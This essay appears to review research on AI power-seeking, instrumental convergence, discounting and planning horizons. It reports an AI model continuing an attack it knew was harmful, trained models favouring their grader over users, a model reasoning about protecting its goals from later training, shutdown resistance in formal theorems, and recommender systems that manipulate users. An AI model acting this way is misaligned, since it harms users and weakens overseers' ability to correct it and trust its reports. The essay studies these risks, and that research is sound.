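Their theorem on keeping options open applies when the possibilities after one action include a relabelled copy of the possibilities after another, and the agent cannot reach those states later by some other route. At any discount factor, at least as many reward functions then favour the action with more possibilities as favour the other. The proof takes a reward function that favours the smaller set of possibilities and swaps the rewards in that set with those in its copy, which produces a reward function that favours the larger set.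 Each reward function that favours the smaller set is therefore paired with a different one that favours the larger set.

### How the discount factor changes the result

For γ strictly between 0 and 1, strictly more reward functions favor the larger set if it contains an extra possibility that is uniquely best for some reward function. At γ = 0 this advantage can vanish, because an agent that counts only the next reward compares just the first state behind each exit, however many options lie further on. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, each of those first states is equally likely to be better.

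The change between these extremes is easy to calculate for a choice between shutdown and the right-hand room, again with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Per step, shutdown is worth its own reward. The room is worth (1−γ) times the reward for its entrance plus γ times the reward for the better end state. A random number of this kind falls below x with probability x, so the chance that the room is better equals its average worth:

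(1−γ)/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

The same reasoning works for n end states at the far end of a corridor of k states. The chance that entering the corridor is better than shutdown is then

1/2 + γᵏ × ( n/(n+1) − 1/2 )

| Discount factor | Two end states, corridor of 1 | 1,000 end states, corridor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 68% |
| 0.999 | 67% | 95% |
| Approaching 1 | 67% | 99.9% |

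The 1,000 distant end states have almost no effect on the choice of an agent with an effective horizon of 10 steps, but they nearly determine the choice of an agent with a horizon of 1,000. An agent that ignored everything after the first 100 steps would stay at 50 per cent, which is part of the appeal of proposals to limit planning.

Turner and colleagues' other main theorem covers only agents that maximise average reward, the case they identify with γ = 1. Average reward depends only on the pattern of states the agent finally settles into, so temporary gains don't matter. If one set of patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and the two sets share no states with the remaining patterns worth considering, the agent tends to end up in the larger set. Shutdown is a single pattern, so the agent avoids it under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who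 stays alive can still reach thousands of patterns, while a dead player has only the "game over" screen. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

The theorem covers where an agent ends up, which can differ from what it does on the way. A robot may pass through the middle of a room even if it is unlikely to stay there forever. Turner and colleagues also construct an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Their proofs assume a perfect planner in a finite, fully observable world. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

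Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, relaxes the assumption of perfect planning. It extends the results to many decision procedures that can pursue different goals when their parameters change. As the power at stake increases, a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking.

### When the planner itself is uncertain about distant rewards

Turner and colleagues average over possible reward functions in their analysis, but the agent in their theory knows its own. A coarse planner may itself be uncertain about reward, because its model may show that two distant situations are reachable but lack the detail to predict which will be more rewarding. The value of keeping both available then depends on whether the agent expects to learn which is better before it has to choose.

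Suppose the agent knows only that the reward of each of the two end states lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If it expects to learn both rewards before choosing, it can choose the better one, so the pair is worth 2/3 per step on average. If it has to choose without learning more, the pair is worth 1/2, the same as either end state alone. If it expects to learn the rewards in time with probability p, the pair is worth 1/2 + p/6, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as p/6 in reward per step to keep the second option.

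An agent that expects to learn more about its rewards averages the best achievable value over possible reward functions. The formal definition of power uses the same average, apart from the scale and a correction for the current state. A planner that is uncertain about distant rewards but expects to learn more about them therefore has a reason of its own to seek power in the formal sense.

This is an inference from the definition, and Turner and colleagues do not prove it. It assumes that the agent represents its uncertainty as a range of possible rewards, takes its own future learning into account, and can keep the options open until the information arrives. Turner's thesis describes a related game in which a person tells the AI its objective only after the AI has started to act. The AI's best strategy is to maximise its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives.

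A detailed forecast can make the spare option worthless. If the agent already knows that the two end states are worth 0.9 and 0.3, it loses nothing when the second becomes unavailable. In this respect, a planner with a coarse view of the future can have more reason to keep its options open than one with an exact view.

Merging states can also remove that reason. If a planner treats the two end states as one and gives it their average reward, the merged state is worth 1/2, the same as shutdown. But if the planner learned the merged state's value from experience, after choosing the better end state each time, the value would be about 2/3, which is higher than shutdown's even though the same states are merged. To know whether a coarse planner had this incentive, an engineer would need to check how it calculates the values of merged states.

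The same mathematics complicates one remedy for side effects. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving the agent extra reward for keeping future tasks possible, but without a baseline, this rewards something very close to formal power. Turner's own method, attainable utility preservation, instead penalises the agent for changing its ability to complete a set of other tasks.

### Thorstad's objection about degree

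Even if power is useful for most goals, an agent might not pursue it, and might not pursue it far enough to threaten humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Goal realisation: some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
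- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal pursuit does not follow from goal realisation, because agents can have several goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The step to catastrophic goal pursuit is even larger. Most people seek some money and influence, but very few would do great harm to get more, and almost nobody tries to rule the world.

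Defenders of the argument often fill the gap by predicting that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but a system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. The argument needs agents that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Known failures fall well short of this. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad notes that many such examples come from very simple systems, and expects training on a broader range of situations to make large errors less likely.

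Thorstad also asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours in order to cure cancer faster, a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence of how a model would act, since Claude Mythos 5 also recognised harm when asked but continued its attack anyway, though that attack fell far short of disempowering humanity.

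### Thorstad's case against the theorems

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not establish catastrophic goal pursuit. At most, they support the claim that an agent would resist shutdown. That could help explain why people might fail to stop an agent already trying to disempower them, but it does not establish that the agent would try. Power-seeking in the theorems' formal sense is also compatible with benign goals, since it includes an agent putting itself in a better position to save whales or benefit humanity.

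Another objection is to how the theorems count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the only alternative is the room with two end states, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 98 per cent of shuffles. By the same reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown, most agents should choose to be harmless forever.

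Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the prediction is right, designers could remove the danger by adding Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same as shutdown, then the number of states was always a poor guide to its behaviour.

The objection is especially relevant to coarse planners, because a state abstraction determines which situations count as separate states. The original prediction would hold again if a model merged all of Dreamland into "inactive", but would reverse if the model distinguished every sheep. We therefore can't infer much from a count of options without knowing which differences matter to the agent. Krakovna and colleagues' reachability penalty has the same weakness.

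Thorstad's last objection is that an agent maximises its own values, and shuffled versions of those values do not affect its choices. Suppose it values shutdown at 3, the end states on the left at 2, and those on the right at 1. It will shut itself down, even though many shuffles of these values would make it do something else. The shuffles matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad compares the agent to a person who helps an old woman across the road and would never rob her. Listing more crimes the person could commit does not make the person any more likely to commit one.

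This is a strong objection to treating a count of reward functions as a probability. It is weaker when the agent is uncertain about its own distant rewards, because the agent then considers the alternatives when it plans. Such an agent has a motive to keep its options open even if no other agent could easily have had different values. But Thorstad's point about degree still applies. A planner unsure how best to help people might keep several projects going without taking anything from anyone.

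Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, reached a partly similar conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence*. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to keep options available is also weaker than a drive to make them as secure as possible. On Gallow's account, showing that agents will seek power in a troubling sense requires more substantive assumptions about their nature and motivations.

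### When power-seeking becomes predictable

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to Gallow and to earlier work by Thorstad with a partial defence. Most power-seeking theorems assume a discounted sum of rewards, and he wanted a result that did not. His agent makes a series of choices, some of them followed by chance events, until it reaches a final outcome. It values only that outcome and chooses so as to maximise expected value. The model has no discount factor, so an outcome's value does not fall with the number of steps needed to reach it.

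In Tarsney's sense, a position gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the one that offers more. If the range expands in every direction, as it might with more money or computing hardware, the agent will almost certainly choose that position.

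Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivially true. Tarsney replies that even these simple results have consequences, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept some loss or risk to reach it. The results also imply that free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can ignore what it learned and still do everything it could have done before. This fits the case of the uncertain planner, which gains from waiting for detail only if the improvement in its choice is worth more than what it loses by waiting.

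In real choices, one option rarely gives an agent more power in every respect. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, if there are ten possible outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest with 1/12 each.

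An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should choose the first position, because it is certain to be satisfied there and has only an 11/12 chance of being satisfied in the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should choose the second position, where its chance of success is 1/4 rather than 1/9. Predicting the choice therefore requires some knowledge of the agent's goals.

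Instrumental convergence becomes a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power makes almost any goal easier to achieve, so comparing different kinds of power largely stops being a problem. The agent may still decline if the attempt is too risky or its present prospects are already good. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.95 to the agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent that can otherwise expect 0.5 should try if its chance of success is above about 53 per cent, while one that can otherwise expect 0.9 needs a chance above about 95 per cent.

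Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals, and seeking power carries high risks and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. If AI agents live in a world like that, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do. So Thorstad and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney accepts that he has not shown that real systems will have anything like random goals, and Thorstad does not deny that power is useful.

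Tarsney also leaves open whether an agent that gains power must take it from others. In one of his examples, a group of friends orders a pizza, and each would happily accept anyone else's choice of toppings. Each friend has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. An agent might also be directly averse to seeking power, so it could refuse to do so even when power would serve its other goals.

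### Evidence from trained models

Both philosophers leave the question of which goals training produces to experiment. Krakovna and Kramár approached it mathematically in 2023 with *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, which builds on Turner and colleagues' model. More recent work examines language models, and much of it concerns reward-seeking, in which a model learns to pursue whatever its grader will reward instead of the intended task.

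Reward-seeking is different from power-seeking, because a model could try to please its grader in every task without planning beyond that task. But reward-seeking is a general goal that control over the grading process would serve, so its spread would make Thorstad's comparison with well-brought-up humans less reassuring.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if 1,000 training episodes are split evenly among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 episodes of practice. With 100 environments, it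 gets 10. A strategy that works everywhere gets all 1,000 in both cases.

The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start of training, enough variety can make it dominant by the end. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability raises the variety needed by roughly the same factor. But the same variety could also favour useful general skills. Thorstad relies on broad training to reduce errors in a model's goals, so variety alone does not determine whether training makes a model safer.

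Experimental results differ between models. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported testing versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which preference it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Together, the results suggest that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but does not always do so.

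Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour because they lead to highly rewarded behaviour. The paper says it is far from certain that models will develop any of them. Training techniques can help a model with the intended motivations score almost as well, which would reduce the others' advantage.

Bostrom and others also expect preserving one's goals to be useful for almost any purpose, and there is some evidence of reasoning that could help a model do this. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its present actions might affect later training. It sometimes considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future, and took this into account when deciding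 what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

In Højmark and Newman's examples, the model appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting matched its developers' intentions. They warn that the same reasoning could help a model preserve harmful goals by behaving well until training ends. The examples show that a current model can look beyond its immediate task without being told to, but they are occasional transcripts and do not measure how often models seek resources or resist shutdown.

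## Whether blurred foresight acts like discounting

A blurred forecast might only reduce the weight an agent gives to later events. A coarse planner would then behave like an agent with a short horizon, and the arguments for and against short horizons would apply to it. But blur can also change what an agent expects, which can lead it to act on a wrong expectation even if it does not discount the future.

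### A forum dispute about limited computation

In a LessWrong discussion of Kaj Sotala's question *Best career models for doing research?*, posted on 7 December 2010 (GreaterWrong, 2010), Tim Tyler argued that limited computation makes agents discount the future. His opponent defended discounting as a basic preference and thought that limited computation only makes an agent's calculations less accurate.

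They were partly arguing about Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Against Discount Rates*. Yudkowsky accepts that inflation, other investment opportunities and possible catastrophes can make later resources worth less. But he rejects the idea that clean water for a family in 2008 is in itself 5 per cent more important than clean water for a similar family in 2009.

Tyler's main example was computer chess. A weak program searches only positions close to the current one, so it falls for sacrifices, in which the opponent gives up a piece now to win later. The program seems to favor short-term gains, and stronger programs that search further do this less. Tyler counted the weak program's neglect of later positions as a kind of discounting.

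His opponent replied that chess involves no discounting, because a win in 50 moves is worth as much as a win in five. When a program stops searching, it is supposed to estimate the final result from the position it has reached. He argued that an agent short of computing power should therefore switch to a less accurate calculation that needs less computation and still account for the distant future, which is in effect coarse representation. Tyler, in effect describing truncation, answered that a go program with a million cycles per second cannot look 150 moves ahead, however much weight it gives the result.

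The opponent also doubted that uncertainty in general would produce the exponential decline of ordinary discounting, and asked for a worked example. One of the opponent's own examples can serve as one. Someone plays go indefinitely, gaining 1 for each win and losing 1 for each loss. Every six months a small stroke turns 5 per cent of the player's wins into losses, and every year a new insight turns 10 per cent of the losses into wins. The opponent guessed that this did not justify discounting, but had not calculated it.

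If the events arrive on schedule, with the insight at the end of each year, a win rate of w becomes

0.81w + 0.1

after one year. From any starting point, the win rate approaches about 53 per cent. A player who starts at 70 per cent is 10 percentage points ahead of one who starts at 60, but only about 1 point ahead after ten years. The benefit of a lesson taken today therefore fades by about 19 per cent a year, much as if the player discounted it. Yet a game in ten years still counts as much as a game today. The player's prospects also drift towards a long-run average rather than towards zero, and forecasts made with poor information behave in a similar way.

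### How a patient agent comes to look impatient

The economists Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, modeled an agent that values every moment equally but forecasts later events less accurately. Suppose an event t steps away has a true value u, which the agent does not know. From experience with similar events, the agent has a prior belief that such values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It can also simulate the event, which gives an estimate equal to u plus a random error. The error is zero on average, and its variance v(t) grows with the delay.

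The best forecast combines the two sources and gives more weight to the one with the smaller variance. The weight on the simulation is

D(t) = (1/v(t)) / (1/v(t) + 1/σ²) = 1 / (1 + v(t)/σ²)

and the rest of the weight goes to the prior mean. Averaged over the random errors, the forecast is

μ + D(t) × (u − μ)

Now suppose the error variance grows by the same amount c at each step, so v(t) = ct. Writing α for c/σ², the weight becomes

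D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

Economists often use this hyperbolic curve to describe impatient people. When the prior mean is zero, the average forecast is D(t) × u, the same value a discounting agent would use. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fitted a discount function to the agent's choices would recover D(t), even though the agent has no preference for earlier rewards. They call this as-if discounting.

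The forum commenter's doubt about exponential decline was reasonable. For as-if discounting to follow γᵗ, the error variance has to equal σ² × (1/γᵗ − 1), which grows exponentially, and Gabaix and Laibson consider that assumption "heroic". It is less far-fetched for a world model that feeds each prediction into the next. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds independent noise of variance q. After t steps, the error variance is

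v(t) = q × (L²ᵗ − 1) / (L² − 1)

If L is above 1, D(t) eventually falls by a factor of L² per step. If q also equals σ² × (L² − 1), the decline is exactly exponential from the first step. With L = 1.05, the as-if discount factor is about 0.91, which gives an effective horizon of about 11 steps. An agent designed with γ = 1 could therefore choose as though γ were 0.91. At L = 1 the formula gives the hyperbolic curve, and below 1 the errors level off, so D(t) stops falling.

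### A distant harm that looks like a benefit

Discounting moves every value towards zero, while blur moves it towards the prior mean. Gabaix and Laibson illustrate the difference with α = 0.1, a prior mean of 1 and an event whose true value is −1. At a delay of 90 steps, D is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and the average forecast is

1 + 0.1 × (−1 − 1) = 0.8

An agent with perfect foresight that discounted at γ = 0.99 would value the same event at −1 × 0.99⁹⁰, or about −0.4. The table gives the same comparison for other delays and prior means.

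| Delay in steps | Discounting at γ = 0.99 | Blur, prior mean 0 | Blur, prior mean 1 | Blur, prior mean −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | −0.90 | −0.50 | 0 | −2 |
| 30 | −0.74 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −2.5 |
| 90 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.80 | −2.8 |
| 490 | −0.007 | −0.02 | 0.96 | −2.96 |

With a prior mean of zero, blur resembles discounting. With a prior mean of 1, the agent's forecast for an event worth −1 turns from negative to positive at 10 steps, and at 90 steps the agent would on average give up as much as 0.8 to bring the event about. A discounting agent would never do this, because with any γ above zero it will avoid a harm it foresees if it loses nothing by doing so. With a pessimistic prior, the blurred agent overestimates the harm and may give up too much to prevent it.

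The figures for blur are averages, and individual forecasts vary. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, forecasts at 90 steps have a standard deviation of 0.3, so fewer than 1 in 200 forecasts would correctly predict a loss.

The agent is reasoning correctly. Under this prior, an event worth −1 is unusually bad, two standard deviations below the mean. Most events that the agent forecasts at 0.8 turn out well, and their true values average 0.8. Engineers who checked the average accuracy of its forecasts would find nothing wrong, because the large errors occur with rare harms and rare benefits.

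Blur can also cause a bad decision without changing the sign of a forecast. Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving costs 2 and hitting the pothole will cost 4, but most potholes are small, with an average cost of 1. If the variance of the driver's error is nine times the variance of the prior, D is 0.1 and the average forecast is a cost of 1.3. This is less than the cost of swerving, so the driver stays on course and hits the pothole. The mistake comes from a poor forecast and doesn't imply that the driver cares little about the next few seconds.

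How often the sign changes depends on the prior. Gabaix and Laibson expect people's prior means to be close to zero, because good and bad events are both common and even pleasant events take up time they could have spent on something else. An AI agent's prior would come from its training data or its designers. If most projects in the data succeeded without serious harm, the agent would expect a distant project it knew little about to do the same. The plant agent with no groundwater variable is an extreme case, because D is zero for any difference that depends on groundwater.

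### Preferences that reverse with time

Yudkowsky warns in *Against Discount Rates* that any discount curve other than the exponential gives an agent goals that conflict over time. The hyperbolic curve with α = 0.1 has this effect. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 6 and a reward of 10 that comes ten steps later. Ninety steps before the first reward, the 6 is worth 6/10 = 0.60 and the 10 is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, so the agent plans to wait for the 10. Its preference reverses five steps before the first reward. When that reward becomes available, it is worth 6 and the later one is worth 10/2 = 5, so the agent takes the 6.

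An agent that discounts exponentially does not reverse its preference in this way. At γ = 0.99, it values the 10 about 1.5 times as much as the 6 however far away the rewards are, because moving both one step closer divides both values by the same γ. If the choice recurs every 20 steps, the hyperbolic agent can always plan to wait for the 10 next time and still take the 6 each time.

How the agent responds to the reversal depends on what causes it. If its preferences really follow the hyperbolic curve and it can foresee its own behaviour, then from 90 steps away it should be willing to give up as much as 0.31 to force its later self to wait. An as-if discounter also reverses its choice on average, but it has no reason to give up anything for a commitment, because it expects to have better information later and would rather choose then. An observer who knew the true values might still want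 to bind it to its earlier plan.

Gabaix and Laibson think as-if discounting may help explain why markets offer few products whose only purpose is commitment. In most experiments, people show only a weak desire to restrict their later choices and will pay little or nothing to do so. This fits as-if discounting, but it also fits hyperbolic discounting by people who wrongly expect to stick to their plans.

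Whether an AI agent truly discounts hyperbolically or only appears to could affect how easily people can correct it. If it truly does and expects its preferences to reverse, it has a reason to lock in its current plan, and some ways of doing so would also make the plan harder for people to change. Blurred foresight that only looks like discounting does not by itself give the agent this reason.

### Restraint that fades as forecasts improve

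An as-if discounter becomes more patient when it forecasts better. If an agent averages n independent simulations, the error variance and α both fall by a factor of n. In the example with a prior mean of 1 and a true value of −1, the forecast changes sign at 10 steps with one simulation, at 100 steps with ten, and at 1,000 steps with a hundred. At a delay of 90 steps, the average forecast is 0.8 with one simulation, −0.05 with ten, and −0.83 with a hundred. More computation therefore reveals the harm, but only if the simulations make independent errors, since a hundred simulations from a model with no groundwater variable would all miss the contamination.

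Better forecasts can also remove an agent's restraint. Suppose an agent can spend 1 now on a project that will yield 10 after 500 steps, and its prior mean for the yield is zero. At α = 0.1, its average forecast of the yield is 10/51, or about 0.2, so the agent usually declines. At α = 0.01, the average forecast is 10/6, or about 1.7, so the agent usually goes ahead. An agent with perfect foresight and a discount factor of γ = 0.98 values the yield at about 0.0004. This agent's restraint comes from its objective, so better forecasts would not weaken it.

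A weak model might gather few resources, such as computing hardware, because it cannot predict what they would lead to. A stronger model with the same goals might pursue them. This matters for safety because developers who saw only the weak model's choices could mistake its poor foresight for a preference.

One way to distinguish blurred foresight from discounting is to improve the agent's information and see whether its apparent impatience decreases. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in an on-screen foraging task with similar timing. People chose more patiently when researchers gave them an extra hour to think about how to divide a task between now and later. Older workers who learned how delaying their pension would increase it were less likely to retire early. Some of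 these studies have other possible explanations, and Gabaix and Laibson accept that people may also have a true preference for earlier rewards. But a fixed discount factor alone would not explain why the same monkeys were patient in one task and impatient in another.

Tyler proposed a similar test for discounting due to the risk of death. If an agent adopts a safer way of life and its discounting does not change, the discounting is probably part of its basic preferences.

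The two forum commenters also disagreed about design. Tyler wanted designers to leave most discounting out of a machine's ultimate goals, so that any discounting due to limited resources would shrink as resources became cheap. His opponent wanted to build in a steep discount rate, because very patient machines would be hard to control through market incentives. Tyler replied that a sufficiently powerful machine would get its way whatever its discount rate. A built-in rate would at least persist as forecasting improved, if the machine kept its original objective.

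### Why a short horizon can suit a poor model

Designers sometimes shorten an agent's planning horizon because its model is poor. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why this can improve the agent's choices even when computation is unlimited. The agent estimates the environment's transition probabilities from data and then plans as if the estimates were exactly right. The researchers judge the resulting policy by a true discount factor, such as 0.99, but let the agent plan with a lower one.

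Their explanation is overfitting, in which a learner treats chance features of its data as real patterns. At γ = 0, the best policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Errors in the transition probabilities therefore do no harm, and if there are no ties, only one policy can be best. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on the transition probabilities. In an environment with 10 states and 2 actions, the number can rise from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With many candidates and little data, the policy that looks best may do so only by chance.

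Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss, meaning how much worse the chosen policy can be than the truly best one. With H for the effective horizon the agent plans with and Hₜ for the true one, the loss is very likely to be at most

R × (Hₜ − H) + 2 × R × H² × c

Here R is the largest possible reward. The number c is

c = √( log(2SAP/p) / 2n )

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, P the number of policies that could be best, n the number of observations of each action in each state, and p the accepted probability that the limit fails. The first term is the cost of planning too short, and it falls as H grows. The second is the cost of trusting a poor model, and it rises with the square of H.

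If c is treated as a constant, the limit is lowest at H = 1/(4c). Because c is inversely proportional to the square root of n, an agent needs four times as much data to justify doubling its horizon. The formula is too pessimistic for choosing horizons in practice. For 10 states and 2 actions, with P at its maximum of 1,024 and p at 5 per cent, an agent would need about 11,000 observations of every action in every state to justify a horizon of just 10 steps.

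In experiments, agents needed much less data to benefit from looking beyond the next reward. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. For each environment, they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 sequences of ten random actions, and tried planning with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even for the largest data sets. This gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with a true horizon of 100.

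Limited computation had a similar effect when the model was accurate. The researchers tested a planner that simulates a limited number of possible futures in RockSample, a standard problem about a robot collecting valuable rocks. They gave it 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations per decision. In each case an intermediate planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. This partly supports Tyler, because limited computation made it worthwhile to look less far ahead. But the planner's objective did not change, and more computation made it worthwhile to look further.

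Gabaix and Laibson's agent accounts for noise in its simulations by adjusting each forecast towards its prior, while the agent of Jiang and colleagues treats its model as accurate and uses a lower discount factor, which limits the effect of model errors. Lowering the discount factor is a cruder correction because it reduces the weight of every later reward by the same schedule, including rewards that the model predicts well. Jiang and colleagues measured only the reward in the stated objective, so their results do not establish that a short horizon prevents side effects.

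Some environments penalise a short horizon more than others. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, relate the loss to two properties of the environment. Value variation, written κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states under the best policy. Action variation, written a, measures how much the choice of action affects where the agent goes next, from 0 for no effect to 2 for completely different destinations. With an accurate model, planning at γ instead of a higher factor g costs at most

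κ × (g − γ) × (a/2) / [ (1 − g) × (1 − g × (1 − a/2)) ]

where g is high enough that raising it further would not change the best policy. If a is zero, the loss is zero. The agent cannot influence which states come next, so it may as well take the best immediate reward. If κ is zero, every state is equally good and the agent again loses nothing.

The limit falls slowly as a decreases. For g = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and κ = 1, it is 9 at a = 2, about 8.3 at a = 0.2 and about 4.5 at a = 0.02. A small influence over the next state can matter because its effects can accumulate over many steps. Lefebvre and Durand tighten the limit by counting only states where the short-sighted and far-sighted policies choose different actions. They say their results justify short-sighted recommender systems when current recommendations do not affect the outcome of later ones. A system that gradually changed its users'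 tastes would not meet this condition.

Lefebvre and Durand also consider agents that cannot observe the full state, including agents whose observations merge several states into one. Merging cannot increase action variation, and it tends to reduce value variation, because the average value of a group is less extreme than the values of its best and worst members. A short horizon may therefore reduce a coarse agent's performance less than a detailed agent's, provided the policy remains accurate for the underlying states. Lefebvre and Durand acknowledge that their bound on value variation is often loose. The accuracy condition also matters, because merging clean and contaminated groundwater would make them look equally good even though the contamination would be just as harmful.

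### When coarse steps make an agent more patient

Coarse planning can also have the opposite effect and increase the weight of distant events. This happens if the planner treats k small steps as one large step and applies the discount factor only once. The discount per small step is then the number that gives γ when multiplied by itself k times, which is

γ^(1/k)

At γ = 0.99 and k = 10, this is about 0.999, so the effective horizon grows from 100 to about 1,000 small steps. The agent becomes about ten times as far-sighted without any change to γ.

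| Small steps per discount | Effective horizon in small steps | Weight of an event 500 small steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 0.61 |
| 100 | about 10,000 | 0.95 |

Standard options do not have this effect, because the planner discounts them by their duration. A designer who wants larger steps without making the planner more patient can apply the same rule to steps of fixed length. For k = 10, the discount factor per large step would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

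Some designers want the extra patience, and Dutenhefner and colleagues rely on it when they match step length to a goal's distance. But it can weaken a safety argument based on a low γ. In the earlier model of power-seeking, an agent with random rewards chose between shutdown and a corridor of 100 states leading to 1,000 end states. At γ = 0.99, it preferred the corridor 68 per cent of the time. If the same agent discounted only once every ten steps, it would prefer the corridor 95 per cent of the time.

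The extra patience can also outweigh the as-if discounting that comes from blur. Suppose an agent discounts once every ten small steps at γ = 0.99 and has noisy forecasts, with α = 0.1 per small step and a prior mean of zero. It gives an event 500 small steps away an average weight of 0.61 × 1/51, or about 0.012. An agent with perfect foresight that discounts at every small step, at the same γ, gives it a weight of 0.0066. The agent with the worse forecasts gives the distant event nearly twice as much weight, so designers cannot assume that a coarse planner is short-sighted.

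## Whether a shorter horizon removes harmful incentives or hides harmful costs

Designers who want a short-sighted agent have to limit its horizon themselves, for example with a low discount factor or short training episodes. Whether this makes the agent safer depends on the harm they want to prevent. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead gains nothing from a long scheme, but it also has no reason to avoid damage that arrives later. Some researchers who study how AI systems influence people recommend short horizons to prevent manipulation. Others have constructed cases where a system manipulates people even at a horizon of one step, or where a longer horizon removes the incentive to do so.

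In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon. They add the person's cognitive state to the usual decision model, including anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Because the system can change this state, the same action can earn different rewards at different times. In most of their examples, the system maximises the total of real-time rewards, where each step's reward is determined by the person's state at that step. A recommender system that learns from clicks works roughly like this.

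A shorter horizon limits the kinds of influence a system can carry out, since a manipulation that takes N steps cannot fit into a training episode with fewer than N. It also leaves less time for influence to bring a benefit. But if influence has harmful long-run effects, a short horizon can leave them out of the system's evaluation, so the system overrates the influence.

### Influence that pays from the third step

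In one example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which earns 0. Bob dislikes the theories at first, so the first one earns −100, but it also turns him into a believer, so each later one earns 100. The total from showing them is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so influencing Bob earns more than doing nothing from the third step. A system that runs forever with a discount factor of γ gains from converting Bob if γ/(1−γ) is greater than 1, which means a γ above 0.5 or an effective horizon of more than two steps.

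A short horizon protects Bob only while he is a sceptic. Once he believes in conspiracy theories, showing him another one yields an immediate reward of 100, so a system that plans only one step ahead keeps showing them to him.

The rewards also do not show whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same mathematical structure for an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired user until the user feels energised and welcomes the nudges. A system that looks only one or two steps ahead would not try to influence either person.

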